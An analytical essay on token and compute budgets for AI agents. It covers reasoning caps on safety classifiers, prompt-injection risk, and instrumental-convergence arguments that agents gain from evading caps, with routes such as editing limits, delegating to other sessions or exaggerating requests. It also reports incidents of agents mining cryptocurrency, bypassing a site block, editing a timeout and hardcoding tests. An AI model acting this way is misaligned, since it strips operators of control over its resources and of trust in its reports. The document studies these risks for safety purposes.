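Limiting a model's room to think has more serious consequences when the model is a safeguard. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the danger of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a cap of 16 tokens, the models used the whole budget on hidden reasoning and returned no scores. With 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 99% to 100% of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones almost perfectly.

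The effect of an empty reply depends on the software that receives it. Leong's software recorded it as a score of 1, the most dangerous rating, so 12 of 31 models at first seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. If the software had treated an empty reply as safe, it would have let every attack through. That mistake would be easy to make because the model returns an empty reply without an error message.

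A cap can also stop a model from scoring harmful prompts while it still scores most harmless ones. Leong found that o3 needed 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, but 117 tokens for half of the harmful ones, which also carried a string of text designed to fool classifiers. According to Leong's fitted curve, o3 would score about 98% of the harmless prompts with a cap of 70 tokens, but it scored none of the ten harmful prompts tested at that cap. An operator who tested the system only on ordinary traffic would think it worked. The harmful prompts were also longer, so harmfulness may not be why they needed more reasoning.

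Safety classifiers can reason briefly and still perform well. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers trained on explanations shortened to a single sentence of about 15 tokens performed about as well as those trained on explanations of about 300 tokens. A developer who wants a safeguard that uses little compute is therefore better off training it to be brief than cutting off a model trained to reason at length.

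### What a model can do without visible reasoning

A cap on reasoning tokens can't remove abilities that don't depend on written reasoning, such as those stored in the weights during training. Even with a reasoning budget of zero, a model does some calculation for every token of its answer, and a larger model does more.

Judging whether a request is dangerous seems to take very little written reasoning. Leong also tested GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't produce hidden reasoning, and told it to reply with only a number. It flagged 41 of 49 harmful prompts that a smaller classifier had missed, and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. Complying with a harmful request also seems to take little reasoning, since Qwen3-8B complied about as often with 100 reasoning tokens as with 16,000.

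These are single judgments and replies, and AISI's results suggest that a long hacking task is much harder to complete on a small budget. But if the cap covers only reasoning tokens, a model may be able to reason elsewhere, either by writing out its working in the answer or, if it is an agent, by saving notes to a file and reading them at the next step. A cap on all tokens across the whole run prevents both workarounds.

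As models improve, they will probably be able to do more without written reasoning. A developer who relies on a reasoning cap for safety would need to test what each new model can do with reasoning switched off.

### Does harm rise, fall or bend as the budget grows?

More room to think can make a model safer, less safe or neither. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a document that an agent will read. Harm follows only if the agent falls for the instructions and is able to carry them out. More thinking tends to make the agent less likely to fall for them but more likely to be able to carry them out. The chance of harm is the product of the two probabilities, as in these invented figures.

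| Budget | Agent is fooled | A fooled agent can do the task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Large | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Here harm rises and then falls as the budget grows, much like the success rate of the times-seven attack on o1-mini. Capping the agent at the medium budget instead of the large one would make harm more than four times as likely.

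If the harmful task is so easy that a fooled agent can always do it, such as forwarding a password, harm depends only on the chance of being fooled. Harm then falls from 60% to 5% as the budget grows, so any cap increases it. If the person giving the instructions wants the harm and the model is willing to help, harm depends only on the model's ability and rises from 5% to 90%, so a cap reduces it. AISI's hacking results suggest that the gain in ability from a larger budget can be large for long, difficult tasks.

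The evidence that thinking protects models against attacks is weaker than the evidence that it makes them more capable. The evidence on protection comes mostly from early reasoning models and small open ones, and from attacks on short tasks. It doesn't establish whether thinking makes a current agent harder to fool over a run of 50 million tokens, during which the agent may read thousands of untrusted pages.

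This is a reason for operators to set different budgets for different uses. A model that checks for attacks should have enough tokens to finish on the hardest inputs, and the system should treat an empty reply as a failure. The case for a tight cap is stronger for an agent with access to hacking tools. Safety tests should cover both small and large budgets, because an agent that resists an attack when it has plenty of room to think may still fall for it when it has little. Testing only at a large budget is more reasonable for measuring capability, since an agent that can't complete a task with 50 million tokens is unlikely to manage it with 2.5 million.

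## Does an agent have reason to evade a cap or seek more resources?

Larger token budgets usually make agents more capable, so an agent that pursues a goal could often do better with a higher cap. Whether it has a reason to seek one depends on what it would gain, what it would lose by trying, and whether its actions can affect the budget.

### Why a small goal can call for unlimited resources

Arbital's pink-car argument applies to energy in general, not only to the energy used for thinking. If one more erg always slightly raises the chance of success, an agent has reason to use all the energy there is, even to paint a single car. Suppose each inspection of the car halves the remaining chance of failure. Ten inspections then reduce it about a thousandfold, and twenty reduce it about a millionfold, but no number reduces it to zero.

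The argument assumes that there is always some improvement left to make and that the agent cares more about the improvement than about the energy. An agent whose goal includes leaving electricity for other people would stop inspecting at some point.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to acquire resources. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless designers counteract it. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess robot that would play better with more space, time, free energy and matter. Nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this to computing power and money. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it would have reason to break into computers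 and rob banks.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the claim into a theorem. Its agent acts in a universe of separate regions and always picks the best strategy available. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. Resources only add to the actions it can take, so having more never hurts. Some regions offer a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources to start but returns them and yields more, as solar panels do.

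If an agent doesn't care about the state of a region, and a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a better plan elsewhere than it could otherwise carry out, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This can hold even if the agent cares about the region a little. For example, if the region's state affects its score by at most 0.1 points and the resources would gain it 0.3, it still takes them. The same would apply to an agent that cares only slightly about staying off a server its cap forbids it to use.

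In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent's goal is to have as many ones as possible in certain regions. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy and use a unit to flip another bit. If a 100-bit region doesn't count toward the goal and the other regions contain at least 100 zeros, every optimal strategy burns at least 99 of that region's bits.

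These results rest on strong assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that exact maximization is impossible in any realistic environment and that their agent is not part of the world it acts on. They can represent computing power only crudely, for instance by letting the agent act just once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. An agent with a compute budget can't compare every strategy, so the theorem shows what it could gain by taking resources but not whether it would find a way to take them.

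### When a larger budget is worth having

For a compute budget, the condition is fairly simple. Let V(B) be the best value the agent can reach with budget B. The agent gains by raising the budget by Δ if

$$V(B+\Delta)-V(B) > c(\Delta)$$

Here c(Δ) measures everything the agent counts against making the attempt, including the risk that someone switches it off and any importance it attaches to respecting the limit.

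Suppose V(B) = 1 − 2^(−B), so each extra unit of budget halves the distance to a perfect result. The last column of the table shows a different agent, which scores 1 if its result reaches 0.95 and 0 otherwise.

| Budget | Value reached | Gain from one more unit | Gain if the task counts as done at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.016 | 0 |
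| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.0000005 | 0 |

The first agent's gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If raising the budget costs the agent nothing, it always has a reason to do so, as in Arbital's argument. Even a small cost changes this. At 0.01 per unit, the agent has no reason to buy more once it has six.

The second agent gains nothing from a larger budget once it has five units. But when it has four, one more unit is worth the entire task, about 32 times what that unit is worth to the first agent. An agent like this therefore has the strongest reason to evade a cap set slightly below what its task needs. Developers can't reliably predict how many tokens a task will take, so they may set such a cap by accident.

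An agent may also be able to remove the cap instead of acquiring one unit at a time. For the first agent with six units, an unlimited budget would add about 0.016 in value, so a single evasion that loses 0.01 would leave it better off, even though no single extra unit is worth that much.

Suppose instead that the drawback of evasion is the risk of detection. Evading the cap gives the first agent an unlimited budget, worth 1, but with probability d the operator notices and discards all its work. Evasion is then worth 1 − d, compared with 1 − 2^(−B) for staying within the cap, so the agent gains from it only if d is less than 2^(−B). With one unit of budget, the operator would have to detect half of all evasions to remove the incentive. With five units, detecting a little over 3% would be enough. A generous cap therefore needs less reliable detection than a tight one, although the bound on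 best-of-n sampling is a reason to prefer tight caps.

None of this shows that an agent will act on the incentive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that resources would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Those values are part of c in the condition above. He adds that arguments for catastrophe need an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

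That objection is weaker for budgets. Thorstad accepts that most people pursue money to some degree, and an agent can overspend a token budget by 20% without wanting to rule the world.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Token budgets are easier to rank. A larger budget normally offers every option that a smaller one does, because an agent can leave tokens unused. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a coding agent with 10,000 tokens doesn't have.

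### The agent also needs a way to change the budget

An agent that would benefit from a larger budget may be unable to do anything about it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and the other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A variable can have value of control, meaning that the agent would do better if it could set the variable, only if a path of arrows leads from the variable to the utility. For the agent to have what they call an instrumental control incentive, a path must also lead from the decision to the variable:

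$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \text{variable} \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

One can test for an incentive to control a variable by asking what would happen if the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, while the actual decision's other effects stayed the same. If the agent's expected utility would change, the agent has a reason to use its decision to control the variable.

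One of their examples is a system that picks posts for a user and scores a point for every click. It would benefit if the user's original opinions made clicks easier to predict, but it can't change what the user thought beforehand. Its choice of posts can affect the user's later opinions, so it may have an incentive to show posts that provoke strong emotions. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), justifies this distinction on the grounds that incentives should predict behaviour and so should cover only variables the agent can influence.

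An agent has reason to evade a compute budget or seek a larger one only if its actions can affect how much compute it gets and more compute would improve its score. Whether its actions can affect the amount depends on the type of limit.

| Type of limit | Can the agent's actions change how much it computes? | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Only if it can reach the limit or other machines | A better result |
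| Soft budget | Yes, by continuing | A better result |
| Compute penalty | Yes, and it may also be able to change the meter reading | A better result or a smaller penalty |

Suppose a hard cap is set on a server that the agent can't reach, nobody will raise it during the run, and the agent can't use any other machine. The agent's actions then can't affect its budget, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the budget, however much it would benefit from a larger one. Omohundro predicts that an intelligent system will treat barriers as problems to solve, for instance by building proxy agents to do the computation it can't do itself, but it can do this only if it has somewhere to run them.

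Real coding agents often have such a path. The password to a company's cloud account would restore the missing arrow, and so would permission to edit the file that sets the limit or to open a second session with a fresh budget. A designer who overlooks one of these will draw the wrong diagram and wrongly conclude that the agent has no incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, as when someone gives an agent a new tool halfway through a job. A path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it would be.

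Under a soft budget, an agent can get more compute by continuing to work, so whether it complies depends on how it has learned to treat the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that models often do badly when they are only shown a budget. With a limit of 36 steps, two Qwen3.5 models scored 37% and 19% on a measure of success within the budget. When the budget limited calls to outside software, the number of calls depended more on the task's difficulty than on the limit. Further training improved compliance, so these overruns may reflect poor planning more than any incentive to evade.

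A compute penalty gives the agent a reason to use less compute once the penalty for further thinking exceeds the benefit. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible as one of the rare exceptions to Omohundro's drives. But a real penalty depends on a meter reading, which the agent may be able to lower by moving its thinking to a machine the meter doesn't cover.

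Everitt and colleagues' fix for the post-picking system doesn't work well for compute use. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that it can't increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. A designer could likewise penalize an agent for the compute a task is predicted to need, rather than the compute the agent is measured using. This would remove the agent's incentive to falsify the meter reading, but it would also remove its incentive to use less compute.

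### Does a penalty on thinking protect itself?

A penalty on thinking also applies to thinking about ways around the penalty, so *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that even a badly specified penalty could partly deter evasion. At the first step, the agent hasn't yet delegated any computation, so the penalty still applies to every plan it considers.

Suppose a penalty of 0.02 per plan leads the agent to consider five plans on average, and one plan in 10,000 avoids the penalty by delegating computation. Under the ticket model, the agent then has roughly a 0.05% chance per decision of ending up with such a plan.

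The protection weakens as the agent makes more decisions. If each decision has a chance p of escape, the chance of at least one escape in T decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^T. In this example, that is about 5% after 100 decisions and 63% after 2,000. An agent that escapes completely also stops being mild.

Partly evading the meter can help an agent evade it completely. Suppose the agent finds a way to hide 99% of its thinking. The penalty per plan falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, so the agent considers 50 plans per decision instead of five. Its chance of finding a way to evade the meter completely rises to about 0.5% per decision, or 39% over the next 100 decisions. The post warns that such feedback could cause sudden changes in behaviour that are hard to anticipate.

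To keep the total risk low, the post suggests a very low chance of escape per step, a limited number of steps or some additional safeguard. A hard cap can limit the number of steps. If each decision takes at least 500 tokens and the run is capped at 10,000, the agent makes at most 20 decisions, and the chance of escape in the ticket example stays at about 1%.

The argument is weak when the way around the cap is an ordinary plan. A coding agent may consider handing work to another session among its first options. The post also doesn't say how training compute fits in, and training could undermine the protection. A model may attempt thousands of tasks under a length penalty. If in one attempt it happens to lower the meter reading without thinking less, training will reinforce what it did. The model then learns the evasion without having to search for it in its own thinking, so the penalty on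 that thinking does little to discourage it.

One commenter suggested penalizing an agent for using negentropy, roughly the usable order that every physical process consumes, instead of compute. The penalty would cover thinking done on other machines, and it would also address Arbital's argument because it would grow with every extra erg the agent used. The designer would still need a way to tell which losses the agent was responsible for, since everyone else uses up negentropy too.

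### Asking for more budget

An agent can also ask for a larger budget. Suppose it has fixed three of five bugs and has 2,000 tokens left. It could report this, estimate that it needs another 20,000 tokens and offer to hand over the three fixes if the operator refuses. The operator then makes the decision with accurate information.

The agent would be pressing if it kept repeating the request after a refusal, or held back the finished fixes until the operator agreed. It would be misreporting if it claimed to need 100,000 tokens when it expected to use 20,000. It would be helping itself if it used a cloud password found in the code to continue on another account. Any of these might get the bugs fixed, but all except repeating the request weaken or remove the operator's control over the budget.

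An agent's request for more resources can be honest but wrong, so an operator can't treat a bad estimate as evidence of dishonesty. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that at every step, agents estimate upper and lower bounds on the budget they still need, and raise an alert when they are unlikely to finish. They tested five leading agents in four environments and found that strong agents weren't necessarily good at this, with a correlation of only about 0.35.

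The best evidence that a legitimate outlet improves behaviour comes from a related problem. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight leading models programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs by hardcoding answers or editing the tests. A tool for reporting faults to an independent authority reduced this to 15.0%, and a written policy against cheating reduced it to 9.7%. With both, the rate was 5.3%, and the models solved about as many problems as before. In 98.7% of the cases where a model filed a report, it didn't cheat.

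The reporting tool didn't make the tests easier to pass, so an agent that cared only about passing them would have had no use for it. The drop in cheating fits Thorstad's point that agents can weigh several considerations. But Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither tool nor policy, and Gomez used only nine faulty problems.

A request for more budget can get an agent more compute if approved, whereas the fault reports in Gomez's experiment didn't get the models extra time. Allowing requests therefore lets an agent's actions increase its budget, which a well-built hard cap prevents. Because approval depends on what the approver believes, the agent has a reason to influence those beliefs, whether or not what it tells the approver is true.

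Requests for more budget are safer when an agent that is refused still has an acceptable way to finish. For the pass-or-fail agent with four units of budget, one more unit was worth the full 1 point for the task. If the agent could earn 0.6 for an honest report of partial progress, the extra unit would be worth only 0.4. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed something similar for training, where graders would reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. The proposal followed an incident, covered in the next section, that OpenAI blamed partly on difficult tasks with no safe way to stop. However, if partial reports earn too much, agents may learn to give up early.

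Giving an agent a way to request more compute doesn't replace limits on what it can take. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades and cooperates only when that gains it more than taking resources by force. If such an agent can take more compute at little risk, it has the same reason to do so after a refusal as it had before asking.

An agent can game an approval process when it can repeat requests without penalty and the answers vary. If an approver grants an unjustified request 20% of the time and judges each request independently, an agent that asks ten times has an 89% chance of at least one approval. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they use best-of-n sampling to jailbreak a model. An agent can also learn to game approval without planning to. For example, if training rewards only finished tasks and exaggerated requests bring more budget, the model can learn to exaggerate.

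Checking every request may take too much work. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of audits among agents' reports. Suppose an operator receives 100 requests a day, 20 of them large, and can check ten. If the operator picks at random, each request has a 10% chance of being checked, and an agent benefits on average from exaggerating unless the penalty for getting caught is more than nine times the gain from getting away with it. If the operator checks only large requests, each of those has a 50% chance of being checked, and the penalty only has to exceed the gain. But an agent could then split one large request into several small ones that nobody checks.

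A limit on the total that an agent can receive through requests reduces the benefit of splitting a large request into smaller ones. If the approver can't raise it, even a very persuasive request won't get the agent more than the limit allows. The approver can also rely on test results and usage logs that the agent can't edit, instead of the agent's account of its progress.

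## Have AI systems overrun, evaded or misspent their budgets?

An agent may exceed its budget because extra compute helps with its task, as the theory of instrumental incentives predicts, or because it got stuck in a loop or misjudged the size of the job. The bill alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so it helps to know whether there was a limit, whether the agent knew about it, and what the agent did just before reaching it. Many recorded overruns happened where there was no working limit to evade.

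### Overruns by accident

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, lists 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents built with open-source software ran up unexpected costs. Khan selected 21 popular GitHub projects that either offered a budget setting or already had a complaint about runaway costs, then searched their bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". The search produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110: the 63 incidents, 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

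A second person labelled the reports without seeing the original labels, and the two raters agreed on 89.4% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. With p_e at about 35%, kappa is 0.837, which is high. But the raters chose among four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. The count of 63 comes from a separate grouping that Khan made afterwards. The catalogue has 82 reports labelled as bugs, so at least 19 are not among the 63, and the agreement score doesn't show whether a second person would have chosen the same 63.

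Agreement about causes was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.44. The largest group, 27 of the 110 reports, is retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails. Another 11 reports involve agents that hand work to several helpers at once. Suppose $10 is left and two helpers each check the balance before starting an $8 job. Both follow their rule and see enough money, but faulty bookkeeping lets them spend $16 together. Khan reproduced this error in a small program, which overspent in all 30 runs. A version that let only one helper at a time use the balance never overspent.

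Most of the documented losses are small. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported spending $235 in four days. The largest loss was about $2,150, and Khan notes that this case dominates the catalogue's total.

Khan stresses that the catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly for having had them and didn't count the runs that went well. The 63 incidents are compatible with a failure rate of one run in a thousand or one in ten million. Khan also looked at 20 projects chosen by popularity alone and found relevant reports in 12 of them, but only one person did the labelling. Khan found no case in which anything prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, though people rarely file a bug report when a cap works, which weakens this evidence.

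A much more expensive case comes from a report on business use of AI by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it from coverage by the news site Help Net Security. An unnamed financial company had an agent correcting errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its formatting tool failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to fix the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000.

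These figures work out to about $3.33 a call. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5, one of the more expensive models, so $3.33 would pay for about 670,000 tokens of fresh input. Either the agent was sending enormous prompts or some of the calls went to other paid services. The rate was more than four calls a second, which suggests that many ran in parallel. Churchill's account doesn't settle either point, and it includes no logs.

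Churchill blames the lack of a limit to stop the agent, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to get more compute. The loop also disrupted live transactions, because the agent could write to the company's billing databases. A spending cap would have reduced the bill but might not have prevented the disruption, since a few calls could have been enough to disrupt a transaction.

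### Do agents know what a task will take?

Bai and colleagues found that models predict their own token use poorly before they start a task. Lin and colleagues tested whether the predictions improve once work is under way. They let each agent attempt a task without telling it about a budget, then replayed the recorded run to the same model, one step at a time, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

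For runs that succeeded, they scored each range by whether it contained the true figure and how narrow it was. If L and H are the ends of the range and R is what the agent really went on to use, the score is

$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{H-L}{R}\right), & L \le R \le H \\[2mm] 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an agent goes on to use 1,000 more tokens, a prediction of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A prediction of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because it is too wide, and one of 700 to 900 scores 0 because it misses the true total. On real software issues, GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true total 44% of the time, more often than any other model's, but its average score was only 0.115 because many of its ranges were wide. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.160.

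For all 20 combinations of model and task type, the predictions that missed were usually too low. On runs that ended in failure, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens. They mostly recognized failure in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little.

The models sometimes gave a useful signal earlier, by calling the task impossible. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time this happened would have cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule would still have missed many failures, stopping 62 of 169 failed runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and 124 of 215 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

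It isn't clear how much of this comes from a lack of ability. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on one of the tasks, a box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They take this as a sign that the model could already make these predictions and only needed to learn the right format. Predicting amounts was harder, and after further training the model's ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Some of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves, since an agent can't know in advance that its next three fixes will fail.

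The replay method measures how well a model estimates the resources it needs. It doesn't show how the model would act under a limit, because the recorded agent had none. An agent that underestimates a job's needs by half might still stay within a real cap by working less thoroughly once it saw its budget running low.

### Dividing a budget among several problems

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget for all six. The tight budget was 20% of what the same model used on such a set without a limit, and the looser one was 80%. In one version, the model wrote a single long response and the budget counted output tokens. In the other, the model was an agent with tools, the budget counted actions, and the agent could see how many it had left. The software enforced the limit in both versions,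 so the models could waste the budget but not exceed it.

Wang and colleagues also had each model attempt every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. Across six models, three subjects, two budgets and two versions of the test, the calculated division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Under the tight budget, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 1.38 programming problems out of six without tools, although its results on single problems implied it could have solved 3.12.

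That gap is partly due to hindsight. The calculation uses success rates that the model couldn't have known when it started, and those rates come from only five attempts, so luck can affect them. A problem that a model solves half the time has a 19% chance of being solved in at least four of five attempts, and the calculation would then favour it as very likely to be solved. Wang and colleagues present the result as a reference point rather than a strategy that a model could follow.

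A fairer comparison is an equal split, which gives each problem a sixth of the budget and requires no advance knowledge. With the looser budget and no tools, the equal split beat the models' own allocations for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its results section. The method slightly favours the equal split, because a problem counted as solved if any one successful attempt had fitted within its share. With the tight budget, an equal split could be useless, as with GPT-5.5, which would have had six tokens for each abstract reasoning problem.

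The clearest sign of poor budgeting is that, without tools, every model did worse on the sixth and last problem than on the first, under both budgets. Wang and colleagues ordered the problems at random, so the last was no harder than the first on average. Under the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of each model's output, compared with 16.7% in an equal split. The models seem to have used tokens on the problems in the order they came, regardless of the chances of solving them.

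Among the agents with tools, the typical mistake changed with the budget. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that the agent missed but that the calculated division would have left enough budget to solve. Under the tight budget, most models missed them mainly because they had used their actions on other problems, which accounted for 95% of the misses by Hy-3, a model from Tencent. Under the looser budget, the most common reason was that the agent made some progress and then gave up, which accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses and 55% of GPT-5.5's.

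A larger budget didn't always help. In abstract reasoning, Hy-3 solved fewer problems on average with the looser budget (0.80) than with the tight one (1.22), although dividing the budget as calculated would have solved more. By Wang and colleagues' standard, Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never substantively changed strategy during their agent runs, while the other four models did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of theirs.

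### Running out with nothing to hand in

Sonthalia and colleagues gave each agent ten hours and five million tokens for a whole project. The agent had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings from which it had to extract a detail. Tokens were weighted by price, so an output token counted double and a cached one counted a tenth. This left about one or two tokens per item, too few to ask a language model about each one, so the agent had to build a method that used fewer tokens, such as writing a program or training a small model. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and were told that the run would end when it was gone.

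Ten models attempted three tasks twice each, for a total of 60 runs. The cap stopped 21 of them. Thirteen of these had already saved the required output, which may be a sensible way to use a budget, but the other eight had not. Four of those eight were runs by OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In one run, a summary of Sol's reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget, and Sol then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another. The budget ran out soon afterwards.

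That run illustrates how a delegated process can exceed a budget even when an agent intends to stay within it. The agent could have checked its balance against the limit, but once it had started the script, its spending no longer depended on its next decision. A careful agent would have estimated the script's cost beforehand, but models made this kind of prediction badly in Lin and colleagues' tests.

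Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the cap, to see how much it had reduced the agents' performance. The agents still had the same instructions, so the hard cap in effect became a soft budget. The table gives the largest changes they describe. A score of 1 is perfect, and on the AI-text detection task, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and task | Average score with the cap | Average score without it | Compared with asking the model about each item |
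|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% as good |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% as good |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% as good |
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Better |

Some of the improvement could be luck, because each repeat was a fresh attempt and each average covers only two runs. Overall, the cap explains little of the agents' poor results. With the cap, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when asked about items individually, compared with 47 without it.

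Agents also failed by using too little of their budget. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the file of items, which displayed the first 49 lines and a notice that the display had been cut off. The model proceeded as if there were only 49 items, answered those, and reported the job finished with about 4.95 million tokens left.

### Did any agent act against a limit?

The best-known early example is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2024. It used language models to plan experiments, write their code and draft papers on the results. Sakana reported that when some experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Many people read this as an AI removing a restriction on itself.

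A more ordinary explanation is that the system raised the time limit as a programmer would. Programmers often raise the timeout when a test keeps timing out, and their code is a large part of what models learn from. The episode does show that a limit isn't a hard cap if the agent can edit it. But it is weak evidence that the system was resisting control, because the system had been told to edit the experiment file and had no way to tell the time limit from the other numbers it was free to change.

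One of Sonthalia and colleagues' runs involved a clearer prohibition, though on access rather than compute. Their software blocked websites that could give away the answers, and the agents' instructions quoted the notice they would see, which told them not to try to get around the block. In that run, GLM 5.3 Flash found that a site was blocked and obtained a forbidden model from another source. Its closing report mentioned the block and the download, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. It may have thought the block applied only to the first site.

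Sonthalia and colleagues had another AI agent audit all 60 runs for leaked answers, and it concluded that an agent had used them only in this run. The auditor looked only for leaks, so its results don't show whether any agent tried to tamper with the token budget.

The most serious reported case is in *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, a coding agent whose developers are affiliated with Alibaba. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some was typical of cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money through large amounts of computation. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alarms kept returning at irregular intervals. When they compared the times with their training records, they found that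 the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

One AI agent's developers report observing "the unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity for cryptocurrency mining", which took compute away from training. They also report that the agent opened an unapproved connection to an outside machine. They say that none of this was requested or needed for any task, and that the model's logs showed the agent itself had started the actions.

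The section that describes this leaves out how many episodes involved mining, how many GPUs were affected and for how long, and it includes no logs or excerpts from what the model wrote. The developers say they analysed their logs statistically, but the section gives only the categories they used, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Other explanations remain possible. A coding agent in training downloads and runs a lot of software written by other people, and some of it could contain a hidden mining program. The traffic would then coincide with the agent's activity, as the developers found. Their statement that the agent started the relevant actions counts against this, but a log can show that an agent started a program without showing that the agent knew what the program did. Publishing the commands and the text the model wrote before them would help most in deciding between these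 explanations.

If the account is right, the mining is a real example of commissioned resources, and a cap on the agent's tokens would have missed nearly all of them. But the agent didn't get more compute for its own tasks, though the argument about instrumental incentives would predict that it would. Mining could be a way to acquire money for later use, but the developers don't report that the agent collected or spent any. They call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training but don't explain what it was instrumental to.

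### Does scarcity push agents towards harmful shortcuts?

None of these cases shows whether a shortage of compute caused the behaviour. An experiment can test this by giving the same model the same choice with and without pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this with nearly 6,000 simulated scenarios in areas such as hacking and biological security. Each scenario gives the model a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool that it has been told not to use. The safe tool fails to complete the task, and messages put the model under growing pressure, for instance from a deadline or a lack of resources.

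Under the strongest pressure, the models chose the harmful tool about 47% of the time on average, compared with about 19% without pressure, so pressure seems to make rule-breaking considerably more likely. But the models differed widely, and the average doesn't isolate the effect of a tight token budget because it combines scarcity with other kinds of pressure, such as threats to the model's own survival or the prospect of more power.

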